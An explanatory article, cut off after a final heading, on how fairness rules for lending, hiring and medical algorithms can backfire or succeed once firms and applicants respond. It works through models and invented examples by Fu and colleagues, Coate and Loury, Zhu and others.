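# How rules on algorithms can reduce fairness and utility: the incentives of firms and customers

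## Fairness rules, utility and incentives: the basic ideas

Banks, employers, insurers and online shops use algorithms to make predictions about people, and use those predictions to decide, for example, who gets a loan or what price a customer sees. Governments regulate these decisions, often through anti-discrimination laws older than the algorithms, and computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of fairness that a law could adopt. Economists study how firms and customers respond to such rules. A bank that must treat two groups alike can usually comply in several ways, some of which leave the people the rule protects with fewer loans than before.

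In economics, utility is how well off an outcome leaves a person or firm, by their own measure. For a bank, it is usually profit. Welfare is the sum of the utilities of everyone affected, sometimes with more weight on some people than on others.

### From a score to a decision

Most of these algorithms produce a score, which the firm turns into a decision by setting a threshold. For example, a higher credit score means that a person is more likely to repay, and the lender approves everyone above the threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the trade-off in raising the threshold, which excludes more people who would default but also more who would repay.

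Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), give the example of a bank with 20 loan applicants. Ten belong to a regular group and ten to a protected group, meaning a group that the law shields from discrimination, such as women. The bank's algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of repaying without using group membership, and the bank lends to everyone whose estimate is above 0.5. It approves 60% of the regular group and 50% of the protected group. The gap is wider among applicants who would repay, with 71.4% approved in the regular group (five out of seven) and 50% in the protected group.

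Suppose that six of the ten protected applicants would repay. The bank then approves three of these six, rejects the other three, and lends to two protected applicants who will default. In the regular group, it lends to one applicant who will default.

The problem in this example can arise without prejudice. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a Computing Community Consortium (CCC) workshop at Harvard, explains how economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, where a lender dislikes a group, from statistical discrimination, where it uses group membership as a clue to something else, such as repayment. The bank does neither, but its algorithm is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in the protected group, perhaps because the bank has fewer or poorer records for them, or because the same facts predict repayment differently. This happens with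 real data. When Fu and colleagues trained a standard prediction method on 3,776 applications to the lending platform Prosper, it predicted correctly for 73% of the men and 65% of the women.

### What the rules require

*Equal treatment* means that a firm may not use group membership to calculate the score or set the threshold. The bank already complies. Fu and colleagues say that standard practice for firms in the United States is to keep protected attributes out of the algorithm's inputs.

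*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, means that qualified people in each group must have the same chance of approval. In symbols, for groups A and B:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

The bank fails this test because 71.4% of repayers in the other group get loans, compared with 50% of protected repayers. To pass, it could lower the threshold for protected applicants until a fourth repayer gets a loan. This would raise their rate to 67%, about as close as such small groups allow, but it would break equal treatment because the two groups would face different thresholds. In this example, the bank cannot satisfy both rules at its chosen threshold. This conflict is common when an algorithm separates repayers from defaulters better in one group than in another.

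*Demographic parity* drops the condition about repayment and requires the same approval rate for each group as a whole. In the example, one more loan to a protected applicant would satisfy it, with six approvals in each group. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. First, a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still comply, as long as the approval rates match. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, the rule forbids even a perfect algorithm that approves exactly the people who will repay, whereas equal opportunity always permits it.

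Both parity rules require two numbers to be equal but don't set how high they should be. A bank that lends to nobody satisfies both rules. A bank can also reach demographic parity by refusing one of its six regular borrowers, so that each group gets five loans. That person loses a loan and nobody gains anything. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off while helping nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can reclassify its most doubtful "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to some needless scans. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by moving white patients from "high risk" to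 "low risk", but doctors will then miss cancers they would have caught.

This happens in practice too, though the harm usually comes with some benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory code of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, and found that it closed gaps by both raising the disadvantaged group's rate and lowering the advantaged group's. It did both because changing the algorithm's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases.

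*Disparate impact* is a legal concept, less precise than the formulas. A neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient business justification. The US Supreme Court accepted such claims in employment in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971) and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. How large the gap must be is partly a matter of convention. US employment guidelines treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The bank's approval rates would pass this test, since 50% is 83% of 60%. The ratio among repayers alone is 70%, which would fail, but the guideline compares whole groups.

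At the end of 2026, whether American lenders can face disparate-impact claims depends on the law and the state. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which ended disparate-impact claims under that act. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley. The Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

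Both sides of the conflict between equal treatment and equal results are now in court. Two organisations, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, sued over the CFPB's rule in October. Rouzer (2026), writing for a group that represents them, gives the case against the rule in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Mortgage lenders want a federal court to strike down a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey. They argue that it pushes them toward race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

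### Direct effects and responses

The discussion so far has treated the algorithm, the applicants and the bank's business as fixed. A rule's direct effect is what happens under that assumption, when the firm makes the one change lawmakers have in mind and everybody otherwise carries on as before. The CCC workshop's report warns against considering only the direct effect, because the people and firms affected by a policy respond to it.

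A hypothetical bank has 100 regular applicants and 100 protected ones. It earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying and uses that as its approval threshold. It approves 60 regular applicants and 50 protected ones. A new law then requires equal approval rates, and lawmakers expect the bank to approve ten more protected applicants. If those ten have a 70% chance of repaying on average, seven repay and three default, so the law's direct effect is ten more approvals and a $2,000 loss for the bank.

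The bank could comply more cheaply by refusing the ten regular applicants just above the threshold. If their repayment chance averages 78%, it gives up only $1,200 of profit. Doing some of each is cheaper still, because the bank makes or loses very little on the applicants closest to the threshold. If repayment chances change evenly on either side of the threshold, the cheapest way to comply is to approve 54 applicants from each group.

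| What the bank does | Regular applicants approved | Protected applicants approved | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before the law | 60 | 50 | none |
| Lowers the protected group's threshold | 60 | 60 | $2,000 |
| Raises the regular group's threshold | 50 | 50 | $1,200 |
| Moves both thresholds | 54 | 54 | about $750 |

So the protected group gets four extra loans instead of the ten lawmakers expected, and the regular group loses six. Fairlearn closed the gaps between groups by changing the results of both, for much the same reason.

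Thresholds are the quickest thing for the bank to change, but over a year or two it can also change how much it spends on data. Researchers disagree about whether a fairness rule would raise or lower that spending. Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to improve algorithms, because under this rule poor predictions about the protected group cost the lender money, and it can reduce that cost by predicting better. Fu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in a model where the firm chooses how much to spend on accuracy.

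To recover $750 from 108 borrowers, the bank needs to charge each about $7 more. Whether it can do so depends on its rivals. In the economic analysis attached to its rule, the CFPB starts from the textbook case of perfect competition, in which firms pass on a rise in the cost of each additional loan and absorb one-off costs. It adds that actual responses are likely to vary with supply, demand and competition. When the price goes up, the safest borrowers may leave first because they have other offers. The bank would then face a riskier pool and have to set its prices again.

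The bank can also change where it does business. An approval rate counts only people who apply. Suppose the bank closes branches and stops advertising in districts where many protected applicants live, so that 50 of them apply instead of 100. If it still approves 54%, it complies with the law but makes 27 loans to the group, where it used to make 50. The CCC workshop's report includes a question about this sort of gap: how disparate-impact standards affect "participation decisions and other quantities that are not directly scrutinized".

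People's responses can also help a rule achieve its aim. If people expect to be treated fairly, more of them may apply, or they may put more effort into building a good credit record.

Firms and people adjust to a rule until none of them can gain by changing behaviour, given what the others do. Economists call this state an equilibrium. The full effect of a rule is the difference between the equilibrium with the rule and the equilibrium without it. This can be larger or smaller than the direct effect, or have the opposite sign. Some markets have more than one possible equilibrium, and a rule might move the market from one to another.

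### Unintended effects and baselines

An unintended effect is a change that a rule causes but rule-makers did not intend. It can be good. Few people would complain if the invented bank bought better data and found more good borrowers in both groups. A rule backfires when it lowers what rule-makers meant to raise, so whether it backfires depends on their aim. In the version where the bank closes branches, the protected group's approval rate rises from 50% to 54% while its number of loans nearly halves. An official who tracked the approval rate would report a success, but the rule backfired if the aim was to give the group more loans.

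Any such verdict also needs a baseline, which should be what would have happened without the rule. Nobody observes this, so researchers have to estimate it. The year before the rule is often a poor substitute. Suppose the protected group received 50 loans that year and 54 the year after. If a recession would have cut the number to 45 without the rule, then the rule added nine loans, although a before-and-after count gives a gain of four.

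"Without the rule" can mean different things. Fu and colleagues compare equal opportunity with equal treatment, so their finding that everyone can end up worse off concerns a switch from one fairness rule to another. It doesn't show how either rule compares with lending under no fairness rule. The CFPB used its own regulation before the amendment as the baseline, and assumed that lenders were complying with it. It therefore listed the effects of repealing a rule. Lenders would save on testing their models and might pass the savings on, while some consumers might face more refusals or higher prices. The bureau lacked the data to estimate how large the benefits and losses to consumers would be.

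Even a correct count of loans is only a proxy for utility, because a loan can leave a borrower worse off. If she defaults, she damages her credit record and may find the next loan harder to get. Fu and colleagues therefore track two rates for each group: the share of good applicants whom the lender approves, and the share of approved applicants who turn out to be good. Of the four extra protected borrowers at the invented bank, about three would repay and one would default, so whether the group gains depends on how much the default harms that borrower.

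There are three broad views on what this means for regulation. The first is that fairness mandates on algorithms can backfire, for instance because a firm that profits less from accurate predictions spends less on them. The second is that rules can end self-sustaining discrimination, in which lenders or employers expect little of a group, so its members see little point in investing in credit or skills, and the expectation comes true. The third is that regulators should change what firms stand to gain or lose from the results instead of regulating the models themselves.

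## The view that fairness mandates can make everyone worse off

Most researchers who study the downsides of fairness rules take the algorithm as given and examine what happens when the firm has to use it differently. Fu and colleagues let the firm choose how accurate to make the algorithm. In their model, a lender under equal opportunity spends less on accuracy and earns less profit than a lender under equal treatment. If defaults cost enough, it also approves a smaller share of good applicants in both groups, including the group the rule protects.

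### The lender, the applicants and the score

The model has one lender and two equally large groups of applicants, regular and protected. Each applicant is either good (would repay) or bad (would default). The lender has no prejudice and no rivals. It gains a fixed amount on every good applicant it approves and loses a fixed amount on every bad one. It would at best break even by lending to everyone in either group, so it needs a score to make a profit.

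The firm chooses how much effort, s, to put into accuracy, for example by buying data and testing models. Each further improvement costs more than the last. With no effort, the scores of good and bad applicants are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they don't help the firm tell the two apart. With effort s, good applicants score between γs and 1, and bad applicants score between 0 and 1 − γs, where γ is how quickly effort separates good from bad applicants within a group.

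The central assumption is that γ is larger for the regular group, so the same effort leaves more overlap between good and bad applicants in the protected group, as it did at the bank with 20 applicants.

The lender's profit is what it gains on good borrowers, minus what it loses on bad ones, minus the cost of effort. It chooses its effort and a threshold for each group to maximize profit. Equal treatment requires the two thresholds to match, while equal opportunity requires a lower threshold for the protected group.

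### Why the lender spends less and earns less

In the main case that Fu and colleagues analyse, the lender sets the regular group's threshold at the highest score a bad regular applicant can have, and so lends to no regular defaulters. Under equal treatment the protected group faces the same threshold, and some of its bad applicants score above it. Under equal opportunity the protected group's threshold goes lower still, further into the band of scores where good and bad applicants overlap. The average applicant in that band loses the lender money. At any given level of effort, equal opportunity therefore reduces revenue by

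γᵣs × (L − G) × [1/(1 − γᵣs) − 1/(1 − γₚs)]

G is what the lender would gain from all the good protected applicants, L is what it would lose on all the bad ones, and γᵣ and γₚ are the separation speeds of the regular and protected groups. L is at least as large as G because lending to everybody isn't profitable. The bracket is positive because γᵣ is larger than γₚ.

This loss grows as s grows, which gives the first result. A better algorithm lets the lender lower its thresholds and approve more people. The lender lowers both thresholds by the same amount under equal treatment, but under equal opportunity it has to lower the protected group's threshold by more, and so takes on more defaulters. Each improvement in accuracy costs the same under both rules but earns less under equal opportunity, so the lender stops improving the algorithm sooner.

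In an invented example, an upgrade costs $8 million and would earn the lender $10 million under equal treatment. Under equal opportunity, the lender would also have to approve more protected applicants, on whom it would lose $4 million overall, so the upgrade would earn only $6 million. The lender would therefore buy the upgrade under equal treatment, for a net gain of $2 million, but keep its old algorithm under equal opportunity, because upgrading would lose it $2 million.

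The second result is that profit is lower under equal opportunity. A lender under equal treatment has at least as much revenue at every level of effort, so it could copy the effort of a lender under equal opportunity and earn at least as much profit. It would choose a different level only if it earned even more there.

Fu and colleagues show that effort also falls when many identical lenders compete until they make no profit, and under any rule that lowers the protected group's threshold relative to the regular group's.

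### When both groups lose

The regular group always does worse under equal opportunity in this model. For the protected group, the lower threshold lets in more good applicants, but the weaker algorithm makes the lender more cautious, which keeps more of them out.

An example that applies the model's formulas to invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. A bank has 1,000 applicants in each group, and half of each group would repay. It earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default. Effort separates those who would repay from those who would default 80% as fast in the protected group as in the regular group. Accuracy costs the bank ks/(1 − γᵣs), the form Fu and colleagues use for this result, where k is $1.567 million and γᵣ is 1.

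| | Equal treatment | Equal opportunity, same algorithm | Equal opportunity, bank chooses its effort again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on accuracy | $871,000 | $871,000 | $474,000 |
| Good regular applicants who get loans | 56% | 56% | 30% |
| Good protected applicants who get loans | 50% | 56% | 30% |
| Protected borrowers who repay | 83% | 78% | 80% |
| Profit | $35,000 | $7,000 | $20,000 |

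The middle column shows the rule's direct effect, which is what lawmakers would hope for. The protected group catches up at the bank's expense. But the bank can then nearly triple its remaining profit by cutting its spending on accuracy almost in half. Because it then knows less about everyone, it raises both thresholds. Both groups end up with the same rate, far below what either had before.

The outcome depends heavily on the cost of a default. If a default costs $2,100 instead of $3,000 and nothing else changes, 90% of good regular applicants and 76% of good protected ones get loans under equal treatment. Under equal opportunity, 83% of both do. The protected group gains and the regular group loses, which is the trade-off supporters of the rule expect.

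The rule does more harm when mistakes are expensive. Fu and colleagues point out that investment falls in the cases where greater accuracy would otherwise be desirable. This happens because of the term L − G in the formula. Under equal opportunity, part of the return on a better algorithm goes to loans for additional protected applicants. These loans lose the bank money on average, and they lose more when defaults cost more. In the invented example, the rule cuts spending on accuracy by 8% when a default costs $2,100 and by 46% when it costs $3,000. If L and G were equal, the bank would lose nothing by lowering the protected group's threshold, and it would have no reason to cut its spending.

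### Data gathered over time and applicants who improve

A lender learns from the loans it makes. If a rule leads it to approve more protected applicants, it should collect better records about them, and the accuracy gap might close by itself. Fu and colleagues test this with a two-period version of the model, in which lower thresholds in the first period make it easier to separate good from bad applicants in the second. The lender still puts less effort into both periods when the rule is stricter. In a risky market, it also approves fewer protected applicants, so it learns about them more slowly and the gap lasts longer. In a safer market, such as the one with $2,100 defaults, it approves more protected applicants, and the extra records would offset at least some of the lost effort.

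Fu and colleagues consider applicants who improve their finances when they expect fair treatment. They assume that the protected group's repayment rate rises to match the regular group's under equal opportunity but stays lower under equal treatment. The lender still puts in less effort under equal opportunity, partly because there are fewer defaulters to screen out. This result concerns only the lender's effort and does not show that the protected group is worse off, since a group with fewer defaulters could get more good loans even from a cruder algorithm.

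A parity rule also does not guarantee that both groups find it equally easy to improve. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) measured the smallest change that would get a rejected mortgage applicant approved. Rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even when the algorithm met the standard parity tests.

### If the groups are equally predictable, or accuracy is cheap

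Equal opportunity is still only a proposal in the United States, so nobody has observed a lender responding to it as the model predicts. The case for the model depends on whether its assumptions fit real lending.

If effort separates both groups equally fast, the bracket in the formula is zero and the two rules require the same thresholds. Switching between them therefore matters only if accuracy differs between the groups, and there is good evidence that it does in American credit. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit records for 50 million people and found that a common credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Thin credit files and other features of the records explained about half of the difference. Better statistical methods barely reduced the difference.

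*Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its machine-learning model, built from ordinary credit reports, predicted default better than a widely used score, with the largest improvements for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The data included borrowers' zip codes but not their race. In Fu and colleagues' model, the distance between the groups widens as the lender spends more. If better modelling helps the protected group most, the distance shrinks, and the lender has less reason to limit its spending. The two studies agree more about data than about methods. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

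Fu and colleagues also assume that the lender can make only one kind of effort, which improves predictions for both groups at fixed relative rates. A real bank could buy data about protected applicants in particular, which is roughly what Hardt and colleagues had in mind when they argued that equal opportunity rewards better prediction. The model supports their argument up to a point. The bank initially earns less under equal opportunity than under equal treatment, but it earns the same under either rule once the groups are equally predictable, so it gains more from closing the gap under equal opportunity. In the example with $3,000 defaults, however, the difference is small. The bank would pay up to about $414,000 to close the gap under equal opportunity and $398,000 under equal treatment, while equal opportunity cuts its general spending by almost $400,000.

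The argument weakens much more when accuracy is cheap. Fu and colleagues prove their result about the protected group only for a limited range of accuracy costs. If accuracy cost a fifth less in the same example, the bank would completely separate good from bad regular applicants under both rules. Equal opportunity would then raise the share of good protected applicants who get loans from 83% to 100%, and the regular group would lose nothing. Fu and colleagues exclude this case because no real algorithm separates people perfectly. But a lender can run out of useful data long before its algorithm is perfect. If it would spend enough to reach that point under either rule, the rule affects only the thresholds, and the protected group gains.

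Another assumption of the model is that the lender is predicting the right outcome. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the equivalent assumption about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The data record who is arrested again, which depends on policing as well as crime. An algorithm that predicts rearrest less accurately may therefore be no worse at predicting crime, and a fairness rule can correct some of the distortion from policing. The objection is weaker for a lender that predicts repayment, because it can see which of its borrowers repay, but stronger for a lender that trains its algorithm on past approval decisions.

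The lender in the model is unprejudiced. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that prejudiced firms are the main reason for having anti-discrimination law, and say they don't mean to defend equal treatment as it stands.

### Rules on accuracy itself

If firms spend too little on accuracy, a regulator could regulate accuracy directly. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies such a rule in medicine. An AI firm builds a diagnostic tool and earns a fee each time a physician uses it. Accuracy costs more to improve for disadvantaged patients, perhaps because the firm has less data about them. The physician cares about the patient but may also earn something from each use.

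When the law requires equal accuracy, the firm chooses a level between the two it would otherwise have chosen, mostly by lowering accuracy for the advantaged group. In an invented example, the groups are equally large and improvements cost twice as much for disadvantaged patients. If the firm would otherwise have chosen 80% accuracy for the advantaged group and 65% for the disadvantaged group, the model's formulas give 70% for both.

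Even so, the disadvantaged patients have a better tool than before, so it is surprising that they can end up worse off. The problem is overuse. A physician who earns money from the tool uses a more accurate version more often, including on patients for whom the medical benefit is smaller than the cost and discomfort. Luan and colleagues find that when physicians face little liability, the result depends on the firm's fee:

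- With a low fee, advantaged patients gain and disadvantaged patients lose.
- With a middling fee, both groups can lose.
- With a high fee, disadvantaged patients gain and advantaged patients lose.

If physicians instead lose something by using the tool, such as their colleagues' respect, the mandate helps disadvantaged patients. So in this model, a regulator may be able to keep the rule on accuracy and prevent the harm by changing how physicians are paid.

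Luan and colleagues also examine a less direct rule, which makes physicians liable when an unequally accurate tool leads them to treat a disadvantaged patient wrongly. Over a range of fees, a little liability backfires because physicians stop using the tool for some of these patients. With more liability, the firm loses enough business that it improves the tool for these patients, and physicians use it for more of them again. Above a certain level of liability, the firm switches to a tool that is equally accurate across groups. A regulator who tried only a low level of liability might wrongly conclude that liability doesn't work.

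### Unequal investment without any rule

Fu and colleagues compare two fairness rules. Elzayn and Fish (2019), in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, start from a market with no fairness rule, where the firm already treats groups unequally because some are less profitable to serve. Their firm buys data separately for each group and trains a separate model on it. Customers are more likely to use the service if it makes fewer errors for people like them. The firm buys data until the next batch costs more than the customers it would attract are worth. For group g, this gives an error of

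error = [q × data cost / (market size × sensitivity to errors)]^(1/(q+1))

where q describes how slowly errors fall as data accumulate. A common case is q = 2, in which halving the error takes four times as much data. If a minority is a quarter the size of the majority and otherwise identical, its error is 59% higher. Nobody has to dislike the minority for this to happen, and its data don't have to be worse. There are simply fewer customers to pay for them.

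Competition doesn't help in most versions of the model. When two identical firms split customers according to their relative errors, the minority's error in the same example is twice the majority's. Group size stops mattering only if customers notice tiny differences in accuracy and all move to the better firm, which Elzayn and Fish consider extremely unrealistic.

They then try two rules on a monopolist. The first requires roughly equal errors. In the example with q = 2, exactly equal errors would cut the minority's error by about 26% and raise the majority's by 17%. The second rule sets a maximum error for every group. Setting it at the majority's current level would cut the minority's error by 37% and leave the majority's unchanged. The firm pays for this out of its profit, so it can't stay in business if the maximum is too low. A maximum also permits some inequality, since the firm may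 do better than required for one group and not for the other.

Both rules make the firm buy more data about the minority, whereas equal opportunity makes Fu and colleagues' lender spend less on accuracy overall. The difference comes largely from what the firms use accuracy for. In their poster *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Error Inequality in Data-Driven Markets*, Elzayn and Fish limit their argument to services such as speech recognition and search, where the firm and its customers both want fewer errors, and exclude loans and insurance. A loan applicant who is unlikely to repay may prefer that the bank approve them by mistake. The lender buys accuracy partly to turn such applicants away, so a rule that makes it approve more of them makes accuracy worth less to it.

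## The view that rules can end self-perpetuating discrimination

In Fu and colleagues' main model, each group contains a fixed share of good applicants, and only the lender decides how much to invest. The strongest argument for fairness rules assumes that applicants invest too, for example by training for a job. Whether training is worthwhile depends on how they expect firms to treat them, so firms' low expectations of a group can discourage its members from training and thus turn out to be correct. A rule that makes firms treat the group better can then raise its qualifications, and firms might then treat it better even without the rule.

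### How a low expectation comes true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) sets out the standard model of this loop. Employers choose workers for a better-paid job that only trained workers do well. They can't see who has trained, but they see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test. The two groups are identical at the start, with the same range of training costs, and the test works equally well for both.

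In one of Coate and Loury's examples, with invented sums of money added, workers' training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and the better job is worth $7,000 to whoever gets it. An employer gains $2,000 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses $3,000 by giving it to an untrained one. Of the trained workers, 70% pass a test and 30% get an unclear result. Of the untrained workers, 20% get an unclear result and 80% fail.

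Employers promote everyone who passes and nobody who fails. A worker with an unclear result is worth promoting if she is at least 60% likely to have trained, which is the case when at least half of her group has trained.

Suppose employers believe that 56% of the majority group has trained. They promote majority workers whose results are unclear, so a trained worker is certain to be promoted and an untrained one has a 20% chance. Training therefore raises a worker's chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, which is worth $5,600. Training costs less than that for 56% of workers, so 56% train, as employers believed.

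Suppose employers also believe that 49% of the minority has trained, so they refuse minority workers with unclear results. Training then raises a minority worker's chance of being hired from zero to 70%. That increase is worth $4,900, so 49% train.

Both beliefs are correct, and nobody gains by changing their own behaviour. Yet 65% of the majority and 34% of the minority get the better job. Employers lose too, because they have fewer trained workers to choose from. One employer can't fix this, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene.

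### How a rule can break the loop or make it worse

If employers gave the job to minority workers with unclear results, training would be worth $5,600 to those workers too. Then 56% would train, employers would want to keep promoting them, and the government could repeal the rule. Coate and Loury thought that equal treatment would achieve this in their model, but that no regulator could enforce it without seeing everything an employer knows about a worker. So they studied demographic parity, which a regulator can check by counting promotions.

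Demographic parity can have the same good result, but it can also weaken the minority's reason to train. Suppose there are 9,500 majority workers and 500 minority workers. Promoting every minority worker with an unclear test result raises the minority's promotion rate from 34% to 59%. To close the remaining six-point gap, employers can promote minority workers who failed the test or refuse to promote majority workers with unclear results. Promoting workers who failed costs $15,000 per point (five workers at $3,000 each). Refusing majority workers costs about $27,000 per point (95 workers worth $281 each on average).

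Employers therefore promote about one in seven of the minority workers who fail. This reduces the value of training to a minority worker to about $4,800. Fewer minority workers then train, so employers have to promote more who fail, and the cycle continues until only 44% of the minority trains. Coate and Loury call this outcome "patronizing".

| | Before the rule | Rule ends the stereotype | Patronizing outcome |
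|---|---|---|---|
| Minority workers who train | 49% | 56% | 44% |
| Minority workers who get the better job | 34% | 65% | 65% |
| Average gain per minority worker, after training costs | $1,200 | $2,970 | $3,570 |
| Employers' profit per minority worker | $690 | $860 | $260 |
| If the government repeals the rule | | The gains last | The old gap returns |

Whether the rule backfires in the last column depends on its aim. The rule lowers qualifications and confirms the employers' low opinion of the minority. But for as long as it lasts, minority workers are better off than in either of the other columns, at the employers' expense.

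The minority's size determines which way of complying is cheaper. If the minority made up 30% of the workforce, employers would refuse some majority workers with unclear results and promote no one who failed. Minority workers would have the same reason to train as the majority once had, and both groups would settle at 56%. In this example, the cheaper way changes when the minority is about 9% of the workforce.

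The effect on training also depends on the level of the threshold. Nobody has a reason to train if everyone gets the job or if nobody does, so the incentive is strongest somewhere in between. Lowering the threshold therefore encourages training if it was very strict, but discourages it if it was already lenient. Coate and Loury prove that demographic parity must end the stereotype if a stricter threshold always reduces the share of a group that gets the job, even after counting the extra people it induces to train. As a rough guide, they say this holds when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even at its most rewarding. Neither is true in the example, where the test is fairly accurate and the average worker can spend $5,000 to gain up to $5,600. Even when demographic parity ends the stereotype, it can do so by leading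 employers to think as little of the majority as they did of the minority.

Laboratory evidence is more favorable to demographic parity than the theory is. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype ends. In the cases where the theory predicted the patronizing outcome, people invested more than expected. Lenient treatment may therefore discourage people less than the model implies, although a laboratory game differs greatly from a decision about years of schooling.

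Coate and Loury generally prefer paying disadvantaged workers who get the better job. In the example, a bonus of $150 would raise the value of training to just over $5,000. Slightly more than half of the minority would then train, employers would start promoting those with unclear results, and the improvement would outlast the bonus. Paying employers is riskier. A small payment would work here, but if employers received more than $3,000 per minority worker promoted, they would promote every minority worker and none would train. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, by Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), extends the model to algorithms that use many facts about each person. It also finds that subsidising the cost of training raises a disadvantaged group's qualifications.

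A bonus doesn't encourage members of a group to train if employers promote none of them, because they don't expect to earn it, however large it is. Coate and Loury think a mandate may then be the only way to make progress.

### Why equal opportunity can do better than equal rates

In Coate and Loury's model, the regulator can't see what an employer believes about a worker. But when an algorithm produces that belief as a score, a regulator can audit it. Zhu (2023), in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, extends the model to let the regulator audit these scores, and proves that every steady state under an equal opportunity rule is non-discriminatory. Both groups then train at the same rate and face the same threshold, so removing the rule would change nothing.

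This is because equal opportunity counts only qualified people. In the example, employers promote all trained majority workers but only 70% of trained minority workers. Promoting minority workers who failed the test wouldn't help employers comply, because none of those workers has trained. Employers have to promote minority workers with unclear results instead, which costs about $6,000 in total for the whole minority. Training is then worth $5,600 to both groups.

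More generally, a person's reason to train is

value of the job × [P(gets job | trained) − P(gets job | untrained)]

Equal opportunity gives trained people in both groups the same chance of promotion. If the test works equally well for both groups, they also face the same threshold, so untrained people have the same chance in both groups too. Demographic parity equalises only each group's overall promotion rate, which is the average of these two chances weighted by how many people have trained, and employers can raise that rate by promoting untrained people.

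Zhu's result guarantees equality between the groups, but possibly at a low level. If the disadvantaged group in the example were more than six times as large as the favoured one, the cheapest way to comply would be to refuse everyone with an unclear result, and both groups would settle at 49%.

Zhu also finds that equal treatment may fail to end the loop, contrary to what Coate and Loury expected. The employers in their model see only a test result, but an algorithm may also use facts that reveal a person's group, such as a neighbourhood, and so treat the groups differently without using group membership. One alternative is to make the firm score everyone as if they belonged to the same group, which Zhu calls "mistaken identity". The 2023 paper shows that small prediction errors do little damage to equal opportunity. But Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, finds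 that mistaken identity works better than equal opportunity when the firm's beliefs are biased. Mistaken identity also ignores race, which Zhu considers an advantage since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions.

Zhu and Fu et al. reach opposite conclusions about equal opportunity, largely because they make different assumptions about accuracy. Zhu assumes that the algorithm predicts equally well for both groups and that the firm doesn't pay to improve its accuracy. Blattner and Nelson's evidence on credit scores suggests that American lenders are often in a different situation.

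### When the algorithm predicts one group better

If accuracy differs between groups, equal opportunity no longer guarantees an equal reason to train. Suppose a firm accepts 80% of qualified people in each group, but accepts 20% of unqualified people in one group and 50% in the other, where its predictions are less accurate. Becoming qualified then raises a person's chance of being accepted by 60 percentage points in the first group and only 30 in the second.

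*Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, by Komiyama and Shimao (2018), therefore considers a stricter rule called equalized odds. It requires qualified people to be accepted at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people. In the example, both groups would then gain equally from becoming qualified, so if their costs are the same, they qualify at the same rate, however accurate the original algorithm was.

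This equality can reduce welfare. Komiyama and Shimao simulated a firm hiring from the 2,028 white and 782 Black respondents to a US survey. The firm wants people with a grade average of at least 3.0 but must predict this from other facts, such as school records and attitudes. Its predictions are better for white applicants. The table gives the best equilibrium under each rule. Welfare is the firm's profit plus the applicants' utility, per applicant.

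| Rule | Gap between the groups' shares of qualified people | Welfare | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points | $2,339 | $1,614 |
| Same threshold for both groups | 8.8 points | $2,305 | $1,597 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 points | $2,411 | $1,565 |
| Equalized odds | 0 points | $1,412 | $1,004 |

Equalized odds removes the gap but cuts welfare by 40%, because the firm has to make its predictions about white applicants as poor as those about Black applicants. Both the firm and the average applicant are worse off. Demographic parity slightly raises welfare, although it widens the gap. Komiyama and Shimao explain that this rule makes the firm stricter with the advantaged group, which can encourage that group to invest more.

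The model takes the differences in predictability from real survey data, but it assumes how applicants respond. For example, it assumes that people improve their prospects by becoming qualified, not by gaming the score. The welfare loss also depends on the gap in accuracy between the groups, so better data on the group that the algorithm predicts poorly would reduce the loss from equalized odds.

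### A temporary rule at the point of entry

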